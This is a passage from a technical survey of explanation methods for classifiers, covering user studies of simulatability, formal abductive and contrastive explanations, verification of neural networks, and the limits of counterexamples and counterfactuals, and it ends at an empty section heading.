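An explanation that helps people understand a classifier should let them predict its labels more accurately. Researchers call this property simulatability, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, a person predicts the classifier's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. Counterfactual simulation suits counterexemplars particularly well because they are meant to show which changes affect the label.

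In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both kinds of test with students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions from them in 39 sessions. One neural network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

Each session tested one of five kinds of explanation:

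- LIME's feature scores;
- an Anchor rule;
- the most similar prototype, a known case with which the network compares the input;
- a path of small edits that takes the input across the decision boundary;
- a combination of all four.

The boundary method most resembles counterexemplars. It samples altered inputs near x, picks one with a different label and as few edits as possible, and shows up to four steps on the way from x to that input, with the model's confidence at each.

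The tests were designed to make it hard for students to score well without understanding the network's behavior. In the forward test, students first studied 16 examples with only the network's labels, then predicted its labels for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions, so any improvement should come from the explanations rather than the examples. The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not do well just by judging whether a review was positive. In the counterfactual test, half of the alterations changed the network's label.

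Before seeing explanations, students answered correctly about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost afterwards, with 95% confidence intervals. The two middle columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
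| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Path across the boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Combination | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 results, LIME for incomes and prototypes in the counterfactual test, are statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result even if no explanation helped. The intervals are also too wide to rule out useful effects. For example, the path across the boundary might have raised accuracy on reviews by 11 points or lowered it by 15.

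The success of prototypes is only limited evidence for exemplars. Hase and Bansal's prototype explanations came from a network that classifies an input by comparing it with stored prototypes, so the network used the example shown to reach its decision. An exemplar from xspells, by contrast, is a new text that played no part in b's decision about x.

One film review shows why a single counterexample may not help. The network gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The boundary method produced the counterexample "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the network labelled negative. Students then had to predict the label of "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was also negative. Across all the explanation methods, only seven of 13 answers were right. The counterexample changes three words,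 and students could not tell which of those changes mattered or whether "teary" would have the same effect as "sappy".

Like many texts from xspells, the altered reviews were often unlike anything a person would write. Hase and Bansal defend including them because a model will label such inputs too. But people may find it easier to predict labels for natural edits, so results could be better with realistic texts.

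Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its label. LIME and the combination had the highest ratings, but the ratings did not predict success in the counterfactual test. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Asking people only whether they like exemplars and counterexemplars is therefore a poor substitute for a prediction test.

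More recent studies of text apply these tests to explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior* (2026) has people and language models predict a model's behaviour and compares several ways of writing the altered questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares explanations based on feature scores with explanations the model writes. The same procedure would work for xspells, with exemplars and counterexemplars in place of the written explanations.

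### Skin lesions and misplaced confidence

ABELE, the image method from which xspells takes its selection step, has been tested with people. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) describes an online survey about a neural network that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs. Metta and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, appear to describe the same survey, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

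The survey had 156 participants, about a quarter of whom had studied medicine or dermatology. For each of ten photographs, they went through four steps:

1. They saw the photograph without a label, together with two exemplars and two counterexemplars, and chose between two diagnoses.
2. They saw the network's diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. They saw ABELE's explanation and rated their confidence again.
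4. They rated how much the examples had helped.

Participants chose the right diagnosis 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The medical group scored 91% and the others 79%. These scores are hard to interpret because nobody did the task without examples. Dermatologists can often tell two lesions apart unaided. The other participants could succeed without knowing anything about what the network had learned, by matching the photograph to whichever pair of examples looked more like it, as the nearest-neighbour classifier does.

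Participants' average confidence rose from 68 before the explanation to 77 after it. But the largest increase was for the sixth photograph, which the researchers had included because the network misdiagnosed it. Medical participants' confidence in this wrong diagnosis rose from 39 to 62, and other participants' from 54 to 76.

ABELE may have worked as intended here. If the network is wrong about x, the exemplars can be convincing pictures of the wrong disease. The obviously mismatched examples for the YouTube comment could alert a moderator to an error, whereas the plausible examples in the skin survey made people more confident in a wrong diagnosis. This result rests on a single photograph, but it is a serious warning for medical use, because the doctors had rightly doubted the diagnosis before they saw the explanation.

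The researchers also examined whether wrong advice has a lasting effect on trust. Medical participants' confidence in ABELE's explanations averaged 78% for the first five photographs, 56% for the sixth, which was misdiagnosed, and 64% for the last four. The mistake may have lowered confidence for the last four photographs, but nobody told the participants that the diagnosis was wrong, and those photographs may have been harder. A second group that saw only correct diagnoses would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

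Participants rated exemplars as more helpful than counterexemplars. The researchers suspect this is because the network distinguishes eight diagnoses. A counterexemplar rules out only one of the seven alternatives, whereas with two possible labels it would show the only alternative.

### Turning example series into verbal rules

In 2026, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues from Bergen and Valencia tested whether example time series become more useful when a language model describes the differences between them in words. In their prediction test, reported in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations*, both people and a language model made the predictions.

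Their black box was MiniRocket, a faster version of Rocket. For each label, they selected three real series typical of those MiniRocket assigned to it. They then had GPT-5.1 write short rules for each class from plots of these prototypes. One rule for the Chinatown dataset was that values early in the series stay very close to zero. Unlike the rules from LASTS, these have no exact definition that a program could check.

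In a first round, the language model predicted labels for new series using either the prototypes or the rules. The table also includes results from a 2025 study by Håvardstun and colleagues, in which people saw prototypes and predicted labels for ten series. Martí-Pérez and colleagues cite those results only for context, since the participants and the purpose were different.

| Predictor and explanation | Chinatown | UMD | ECG200 | Sony robot |
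|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, prototypes | 66% | 96% | 72% | 72% |
| Language model, prototypes | 70% | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Language model, rules | 97% | 92% | 67% | 57% |

Rules helped the language model a great deal on Chinatown and UMD, where the classes differ in one clear way, and not at all on the other two datasets. On UMD, people told the three classes apart almost perfectly from the plots, while the language model did little better than guessing. A language model that predicts labels is therefore an unreliable substitute for a person, particularly when the explanation is a picture.

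The researchers then tested 20 people, mostly graduate students in computer science. Each person predicted ten labels for Chinatown and ten for the ECG200 heartbeats, seeing only prototypes for one dataset and prototypes with rules for the other. GPT-5.1 had written three sets of rules for each dataset, and the participants saw the best set, judged by the language model's own predictions, so an average set might help less.

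Participants' agreement with MiniRocket rose from 78% with prototypes alone to 86% with rules. Thirteen participants did better with rules, three did worse and four did equally well. Nearly all the gain came from the Chinatown dataset, where agreement rose from 80% to 93%. For heartbeats, agreement rose only from 77% to 79%, but participants' average confidence rose from 2.7 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. As in the skin survey, the explanation increased confidence much more than the results justified.

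Every participant saw prototypes, so the study measures what the rules added, not whether the prototypes helped. It also doesn't test counterexemplars. The prototypes were typical members of each class, whereas LASTS generates its examples near the decision boundary, where the classes differ least. Typical examples may be better for learning what the classes look like, and examples near the boundary may be better for learning which small change reverses a label.

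Participants complained most about vague wording. The ECG200 rules distinguish a "slow recovery" after an early valley from a "fast recovery", and readers have to decide for themselves which applies to a heartbeat in between. LASTS avoids this by defining each subsequence exactly, but its readers must compare a drawn shape with a plot instead of reading a sentence. The same experiment could test which works better by giving one group LASTS's examples alone, a second the examples with its rules, and a third the examples with a verbal description of those rules.

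## What a verified example proves, and how far a rule reaches

An example gives the classifier b's label for one input, so a single query can check it. A rule covers every input that meets its conditions, so queries can prove it only if someone submits all of those inputs. Mayne and colleagues could have done this because their tasks had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. For sentences and heartbeats, the evidence for a rule has to come from a sample of inputs or a mathematical analysis of b.

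### What one query settles

Suppose b refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of 800, and a query confirms that it would grant the loan to the same applicant with an income of 1,600. This proves that an input with the other label exists and that the decision boundary is at most 800 away. Further queries can lower this limit. If b also grants the loan at 1,200, the boundary is at most 400 away. If it then refuses at 1,000, the label must change somewhere between 1,000 and 1,200.

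These queries don't rule out a label change closer to x. For example, b might grant the loan at 850 and refuse it again at 900, or grant it at 800 to somebody with a different job. A counterexemplar therefore gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. For a time series, the limit applies to x only if b labels x itself differently from the counterexemplar and the distance is measured from x, not from its reconstruction.

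A search that finds no counterexemplar proves nothing about the inputs it didn't sample. In a latent space with 32 features, 10,000 uniform random draws would almost certainly include none within half the search radius, even if b gave another label to nearly every vector there.

Exemplars prove even less about the inputs around them. If b refuses applicants with incomes of 800 and 1,000, it may still accept one with an income of 900. That would be odd for a bank, but with text it isn't even clear which inputs lie between two sentences.

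Single examples are much better at disproving general claims than at proving them. If a rule is that b refuses all clerks aged 25 or younger with incomes up to 900, one such clerk who gets the loan disproves it. xspells leaves out neighbours that disprove its tree's rule, but a method that prints its rule should show them.

### How many fresh samples a rule needs

Guidotti and colleagues require LORE's rules to be consistent with the surrogate tree, not with b. The rules always hold for the tree, but they may not always hold for b. Sampling can partly show how often they do.

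Let p be the share of inputs meeting a rule that b labels differently from the rule. The chance that n independent samples contain no such exception is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the exception rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Fresh samples without an exception | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
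| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 samples, 3/n is a good approximation. A single exception among 200 samples raises the bound from about 1.5% to 2.4%.

The samples must be fresh, meaning that nobody used them to build or choose the rule. With 500 latent features, a tree can fit even random labels perfectly. Its rules would have no exceptions among the 200 training neighbours, yet be wrong about half of new ones. Trying many rules and reporting one that passes causes a similar problem. If 20 rules each have an exception rate of 1.5%, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes a test with 200 samples.

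The bound also applies only to the distribution that produced the samples. Suppose a rule fails for all farmers and no one else, and farmers make up 1% of the generated applicants who meet its conditions. The rule could easily pass the test, but at a rural bank where farmers make up 40% of such applicants, it would fail 40% of the time.

Testing a rare rule takes more generated inputs but no more queries. LASTS's counterfactual rules for the Coffee data covered about 1% of the neighbourhood, so a program would have to generate about 20,000 series to find 200 that meet such a rule. It can check the rule's conditions without querying b, then submit only those 200 to b. Only about five of LASTS's original 500 neighbours meet the rule. Even if those five had been fresh, the exception rate could still have been as high as 45%.

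Anchor's precision threshold of 0.95 is a claim of the same kind, since it allows up to one in 20 altered inputs to get a different label. An anchor can therefore meet the threshold even if someone finds an exception, which disproves only the stronger claim that the anchor's words guarantee the label.

### Explanations that hold for every input

Some methods do prove general claims, by analysing the classifier's trees or weights. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) define two kinds of explanation for the label of x:

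- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that fixes the label. As long as these features keep their values from x, b gives the same label whatever values the others take.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the label while all the others stay as they are in x.

Minimal means that no feature can be left out. Take a filter that labels a comment spam if it contains a link and at least one of the words "free" and "win":

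b = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃)

Here x₁ stands for the link, x₂ for "free" and x₃ for "win", and each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A comment with all three, (1, 1, 1), has two explanations of each kind:

| Features | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | abductive | with the link and "free", the comment is spam with or without "win" |
| {1, 3} | abductive | with the link and "win", the comment is spam with or without "free" |
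| {1} | contrastive | without the link, the comment is not spam |
| {2, 3} | contrastive | without both words, the comment is not spam, but removing only one has no effect |

The set {2, 3} shows why testing one feature at a time can mislead. Removing only "free" or only "win" doesn't change the label, so a user might conclude that neither word matters. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) warn against the same mistake in exact methods, because two features that are each irrelevant alone may be critical together.

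Each abductive set in the table shares at least one feature with each contrastive set, as it must. If an abductive set shared no feature with a contrastive one, a program could change all the contrastive features while keeping the abductive ones fixed, and the label would have to both change and stay the same. Ignatiev and colleagues prove the stronger result that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. To hit both {1} and {2, 3}, a set needs feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

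A program can use this duality to build an abductive explanation from counterexamples. For the spam comment, it could proceed as follows:

1. Start with the empty set. A verifier, a program that analyses b itself, finds that the label can change, for example at (0, 1, 1). Only feature 1 differs from the comment.
2. Propose {1}, the smallest set that hits this difference. The verifier finds another counterexample, (1, 0, 0), which differs in features 2 and 3.
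3. Propose {1, 2}, which hits both differences. The verifier proves that no counterexample remains.

Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice.

A counterexemplar from xspells or LASTS could serve as a counterexample in this procedure, but would usually contribute little. If it differs from the comment in all three features, like (0, 0, 0), it shows only that every abductive explanation contains at least one of the three. The set of changed features may also not be minimal. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) calls such a set a weak contrastive explanation. One query proves that a set is weakly contrastive, but the claim that no smaller set would suffice is again a general one.

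### Checking Anchor's rules against exact ones

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested how often explanations from Anchor and LIME hold for every possible input. The models were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They translated each model into a logical formula and had a solver search for an input that keeps the feature values in the explanation but gets another label.

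In one example, a small model classifies animals, and Anchor explains why it labels a pit viper a reptile: the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the dataset also has none of these, but the model labels it an amphibian. The exact explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. It doesn't include venom, although venom is the only feature that affects this model's score for reptiles. When the six conditions hold, the scores for all other classes are so low that the model predicts "reptile" with or without venom.

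The main experiment used five tabular datasets and models with 50 trees per class, each at most three tests deep.

| Dataset | Anchor explanations with an exception | LIME explanations with an exception | Average features, Anchor | Average features, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
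| Compas | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchor probably did well on the lending data because one or two features were usually enough to determine the label. On the German credit data, it typically gave two features when nine were needed to guarantee the label.

These results don't contradict Anchor's precision figures, because an explanation counts as wrong here if the solver finds a single exception, however rare. LIME offers no guarantee that its highest-scored features fix the label. Some exceptions may also be impossible, such as a person whose recorded relationship is "husband" and whose marital status is "never married". *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracts background knowledge that rules out some of these combinations. With that knowledge applied, the share of correct explanations typically exceeded 80% for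 SHAP, 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME.

Requiring certainty can also make an explanation much longer for little practical benefit. Suppose b returns 1 whenever at least ten of 100 features are present, and all 100 are present in x. An abductive explanation must fix ten features. But if each feature is present with probability one half, b returns 1 almost every time even when none are fixed. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that explanations that allow a small share of exceptions can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest exact one. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) proves a version of the duality for such explanations. Whether to accept exceptions depends on the use, since a moderator may tolerate one in 1,000 but the maker of a medical device may not.

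### Robust explanations for texts

If an explanation of a text's label had to hold whatever the other words were, it would often include the entire text. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits how the other words can change. The networks represent each word as a vector. For each word outside the explanation, this vector can take any value in a box around the vectors of the k most similar words. An optimal robust explanation is the smallest set of words that keeps the label the same under all such changes, or the set with the lowest total weight if the user assigns weights to words.

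They used this to test Anchor's explanations of sentiment classifiers, with k set to 15 for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional ones:

| Network | Texts | Anchor's average precision | Anchors that fix the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

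A precision of 0.996 is therefore far from a guarantee. But the test is stricter than a test on actual sentences, because most points in the box are not the vector of any word. If the verifier finds no exception in the box, no replacement with the k similar words can change the label. Any exception it finds may be a point that no text could produce, so the table doesn't show how many anchors fail for actual sentences.

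Users can also have the method add the fewest words needed to make an anchor robust, or exclude certain words from the explanation. For two film reviews, La Malfa and colleagues found no robust explanation without proper names. By the duality, changing the names alone could therefore alter the label, at least within the box. This can help find classifiers that rely on who made a film.

The hitting-set procedure often worked poorly on these texts until the researchers added a search for counterexamples that change only a few words. This helped because, as with xspells, a counterexample that changes nearly every word rules out very few candidate explanations.

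### Model sizes and access in 2025 and 2026

A standard way to compute an abductive explanation is to start with all features fixed and free them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether the label can change, and if it can, the feature goes back into the explanation. A handwritten digit of 784 pixels takes 784 checks, and the time for each check can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

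In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) speed this up by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network returns a range that is certain to contain the original network's output, so an explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. LORE's tree comes with no such proof. Explanations took an average of two minutes for handwritten digits, on a network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each. They averaged 20 minutes for small colour photographs and nearly three hours for road signs.

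These guarantees cover only tiny changes. In the digit and road sign tests, the value of each pixel outside the explanation could change by at most 0.01, and in the photographs by 0.001. Even within these limits, Anchor's explanations were enough to keep the label unchanged for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the road signs and 3% of the photographs.

Larger networks require weaker claims. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) studied a network with 17 million parameters and about 230,000 activations, the non-linear steps that make verification hard. With a limit of 60 seconds per check, the standard procedure took four hours per digit and kept 452 pixels on average. It kept all of them because the verifier ran out of time, not because the verifier had found a counterexample.

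Their alternative sorts pixels into three groups: those the verifier proves can vary, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those it can't resolve. It lets unresolved pixels vary during later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On average, this took 74 minutes per digit and found counterexamples for 207 pixels, leaving 249 unresolved. These averages come from only three images, and the network's training had made it unusually robust, which helps verification.

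Boumazouza and colleagues use fast estimates of the network's output range to free many pixels at once. The remaining pixels provably fix the label, but some may be unnecessary. For one road sign network, their method took 7 seconds and kept 322 features on average, compared with 185 seconds and 338 features for the leading earlier method. They also produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, on small colour photographs.

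Progress on language has been slower. Bassan and colleagues explained a small medical text classifier in under a second, but the classifier had few activations, and the changes were made to a sentence's embedding instead of its words. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that proof and verification methods for transformers, the networks behind modern language models, still work only on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies claims about individual circuits within transformers and explicitly doesn't attempt to verify whole language models. Exact explanations also exist for some simpler sequence classifiers, such as the automata in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026).

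All these methods need the classifier's weights or an equivalent formula, whereas LORE, xspells and LASTS need only the labels it outputs. A company can run a verifier on its own model if the model is small enough. Someone who can only submit inputs through a website can verify single examples and test rules on new samples, but can't get a guarantee.

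## Why a changed label does not by itself give the reason

Two queries can confirm that b labels "the stupid brown fox" as hate and "the lovely brown cat" as neutral, but not that the word "stupid" caused the different labels.

### Two changes at once

The second text differs from the first in two ways. Call the switch from "stupid" to "lovely" change A, and the switch from "fox" to "cat" change B. The classifier may respond to A, to B, to either of them, or only to both together. Two more queries tell these four cases apart:

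| What b responds to | "the lovely brown fox" (A alone) | "the stupid brown cat" (B alone) |
|---|---|---|
| only A | neutral | hate |
| only B | hate | neutral |
| either change | neutral | neutral |
| only both together | hate | hate |

Each row has a different pair of answers, so the four queries determine how b responds to these two changes in this sentence. They don't show how b responds to "stupid" in other sentences.

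With n separate changes there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the original pair covers only two of them. For ten changes, that leaves 1,022 combinations to test. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes the same problem for people who want to challenge a decision. One counterfactual is easy to produce, but the number they need grows exponentially with the number of features that the classifier may have used improperly.

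A method that needs fewer queries is to undo the changes one at a time and keep each reversal that leaves the new label in place. For ten changes, one pass takes ten queries and usually leaves a much shorter list. But the result depends on the order. If changes A and B are each enough to produce the new label, the list keeps only the one tested second, and the user doesn't learn that the other is also sufficient.

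Minimal-edit methods such as MiCE often avoid this problem. If replacing one word changes the label, that replacement was enough in that sentence. But a replacement removes one word and adds another, and either change could explain the new label. The classifier b may label "The lovely brown fox" neutral because "stupid" is gone, or because "lovely" outweighs anything else b scores as negative. Trying a bland word such as "quiet" would help show which explanation is right.

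When either of two words in x is enough to keep the label, like "free" and "win" in the spam filter, the program has to change both, so the user again has a joint difference.

A counterfactual can also include changes that have no effect on the label. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines two alternative loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The bank's model would accept both, and gender has no effect on its decision. But if the applicant sees only the one that changes their gender, gender looks like a cause of the refusal. Freiesleben therefore requires a counterfactual to be as close to x as possible, which would rule out the unnecessary change. This works if the search is exact and the distance counts every change. The random searches in xspells and LASTS can't guarantee finding the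 closest counterfactual.

For many xspells examples, nobody could list the separate changes. There is no sensible sentence halfway between "Check out this video on youtube" and "eminem beat eminem in the cross fire". Time series are easier, because a program can copy one stretch of the counterexemplar at a time into the reconstruction. But if the copied stretch doesn't join the rest smoothly, b may respond to the jump.

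### What the generator leaves out

Testing combinations of changes helps only if the generator can produce the feature that b relies on. Suppose b adds the depth of the dip in a heartbeat to the amount of noise in the trace, and labels the heartbeat abnormal if the sum is above 5. A hospital's new machines add no noise, but an old one adds 10, so b labels every trace from the old machine abnormal, whatever its shape. The autoencoder removes noise. For a trace from the old machine with a dip of 6, the explanation could look like this:

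| Trace | Dip | Noise | Sum | b's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 16 | abnormal |
| Reconstruction | 6 | 0 | 6 | abnormal |
| Counterexemplar | 4 | 0 | 4 | normal |
| Counterexemplar with the noise put back | 4 | 10 | 14 | abnormal |

The classifier b would still label the original heartbeat abnormal without the dip, even though the first three rows seem to show that a shallower dip would have changed the label to normal. A saliency map or a rule from the same neighbourhood would also point to the dip. The usual check does not detect the problem, because the original and the reconstruction have the same label.

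The last row gives a way to detect this. The difference x − η(z) contains whatever the autoencoder dropped. Adding it to the counterexemplar and querying b again shows whether the proposed change also works with those details present. The test is imperfect because the difference may include errors in the shape as well as noise, and these may not fit the counterexemplar.

Texts can't be subtracted in this way, and their generators may leave out more. For their own autoencoder, Lampridis and colleagues kept at most 5,000 distinct words per dataset and added the 1,000 most common English words. The limit affected the film reviews and political statements. If a classifier responds to the name of an obscure director outside that vocabulary, no generated review can contain the name, and the examples will suggest that other words decided the label. Many ordinary words probably disappear too, because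 the reconstruction errors are high. A user who suspects a particular name or punctuation mark can test it by changing it by hand in the original text.

A generator can also change two features together every time, as may happen with the V-shape and an earlier subsequence in the ECG5000 heartbeats. More samples wouldn't show which feature changed the label, because none would contain one change without the other. Editing the trace directly could separate the two changes, but it might make the trace unrealistic. If the two features also always occur together in one hospital's patients, it may not matter there which one the classifier uses, but it could matter at another hospital where they occur separately.

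### Counterexamples without support in the data

Even a correctly labelled counterexample that differs from x in only one way may reflect an accident of training. A classifier must label every possible input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. A random forest, for example, may label a small region "grant" inside a large region labelled "refuse", even though the training data has no successful applicants in that small region.

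Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterexample justified if a continuous path connects it to a training example that b classifies correctly, and b gives the same label all along the path. Since b can only be queried at separate points, they replace the path with a chain of inputs, each less than a small distance ε from the next. Their test for an input x works as follows:

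1. Find a₀, the nearest correctly classified training example with a different label from x.
2. Draw many random inputs from a ball around x that just reaches a₀, and query b for their labels.
3. Take the inputs with the same label as a₀ and link any two that are less than ε apart. Those connected to a₀, directly or through others, are justified.
4. Extend the search outwards to more distant training examples with that label, and check whether the remaining groups connect to any of them. Groups that never do are unjustified.

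In this test, ε is the largest distance between any sampled input and its nearest sampled neighbour. The test needs many samples, or it will miss small pockets.

The researchers applied the test to four datasets. They used random forests of 200 trees, and also a support vector machine for the Boston house data. They selected inputs for which more than a quarter of the nearby counterexamples were unjustified, and checked what three explanation methods returned for those inputs. One of the methods was LORE, modified to return examples instead of rules.

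| Dataset | Inputs with any unjustified counterexample nearby | Average share of nearby counterexamples that were unjustified | LORE's counterexamples that were justified, for the selected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 41% | 0.05% | 70% |
| Half-moons (synthetic) | 37% | 7.0% | 83% |
| Boston houses, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 100% |
| Boston houses, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% | 100% |
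| Criminal reoffending | 81% | 26.6% | 98% |

The average of 0.05% for iris flowers is probably a misprint for 5%. The dataset has only 150 flowers, so even one above the 25% limit would raise the average above 0.05%, yet Laugel and colleagues report results for such flowers.

The first column looks more alarming than the second because one tiny pocket is enough to count. LORE also did fairly well on the inputs chosen for their high risk. It matched or beat the other two methods on every dataset, while the share of their counterexamples that were justified fell as low as 63%. Laugel and colleagues suspect that methods do better when they accept counterexamples further from x. If so, choosing the closest one can make an artefact more likely.

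A counterexample can be justified and still not give a sound reason for the label. Logistic regression never produces unjustified counterexamples, however badly it fits the data. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" had learned to do so from its training texts, so a counterexample without that word could be justified. The test detects labels that b assigns in regions without training data, but it doesn't detect misleading patterns that b learned from the data.

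It also requires the training data, which an outsider rarely has, and the experiments covered only small tables. Applying it to heartbeats would probably mean building the chain in a latent space, where decoder errors could break or create connections.

### Explanation or attack

People also exploit artefacts when they attack a classifier with adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that Wachter and colleagues likened to counterfactuals. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

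Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent. They say the difference is in what the inputs mean to people. An applicant can understand "Your income would have to be 900", but people can't make sense of a list of altered pixel values.

Freiesleben disagrees, using the example of a perfect classifier. Such a classifier would still have counterfactuals, since someone could redraw a handwritten three until it became a nine, and the label would correctly change. But it would have no adversarial examples, because it would never make a mistake. In Freiesleben's definition, an adversarial example must therefore be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. A smaller difference is that a counterfactual must be as close to x as possible, whereas an adversarial example only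 has to be close enough.

This also explains why the search so often yields adversarial examples for images. Real pictures fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and pictures of different things are usually far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore likely to lie where the classifier has seen no data and its labels are unreliable. Tables have fewer features with simpler relationships, so a small change is more likely to produce another realistic row.

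Freiesleben's distinction is convincing, but applying it requires more than b's label. If b labels a slightly altered heartbeat abnormal, someone who can read the trace has to judge whether b detected a sign of disease or misclassified the heartbeat. In both cases, the example correctly shows how b behaves.

### When realistic examples hide a fault

xspells and LASTS use an autoencoder partly to avoid unrealistic inputs, but this can make a classifier look more sensible than it is. One attack in Freiesleben's paper adds scattered dots around a handwritten zero, and the classifier reads it as a five. An autoencoder trained on ordinary digits would probably never draw those dots. Its counterexemplars would show a zero gradually turning into a five, and the user would conclude that the classifier looks at the shape of the digit.

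*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) makes this objection in general terms. If a separate model learns what realistic data look like, the examples may owe their realism to that model and reveal little about what the classifier has learned. The paper instead uses properties of the classifier itself to generate counterfactuals that are "only as plausible as the model permits", so a classifier that has learned the data poorly should produce unrealistic examples. The method avoids a separate generator only when the classifier's gradients are available, which is not the case for a random forest that a user can only query.

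Different users need different examples. A doctor asking about one patient has little use for a heartbeat that no patient could have. A developer looking for faults also needs unrealistic examples, because a damaged sensor or an attacker may produce such inputs. Running one search that requires realistic examples and one that doesn't would serve the developer better than running either alone. If the search without the requirement finds a much smaller change that alters the label, the classifier has a weakness that the realistic examples don't show.

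### The prediction and the fact

An example shows what would change b's prediction, but the same change may not alter the fact being predicted. Deleting "check out" from an advertising comment may get it past a spam filter, but the comment is still an advertisement.

The difference is easy to miss with loans, because applicants want to act on the explanation. Freiesleben describes someone who would have received a loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. Reaching that salary might take five years. By then, the model may reject the application because of the applicant's age, or the bank may have replaced the model.

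The review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the main algorithms of this kind find spurious correlations instead of causes, because they lack a formal theory of causation. The criticism is right about causes in the world, since changing an applicant's recorded job in a query doesn't change the income and working hours that usually go with a job. But it is too sweeping about the classifier, because changing only one word does show an effect on b's label.

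*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) adds that very different models can fit the same data almost equally well. One heartbeat classifier might rely on the V-shape and an equally accurate one on an earlier flat stretch. Their counterexemplars would differ even though the patients and their diseases were the same, so neither set could establish which feature reflects the disease.

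### Restaurant reviews with measured effects

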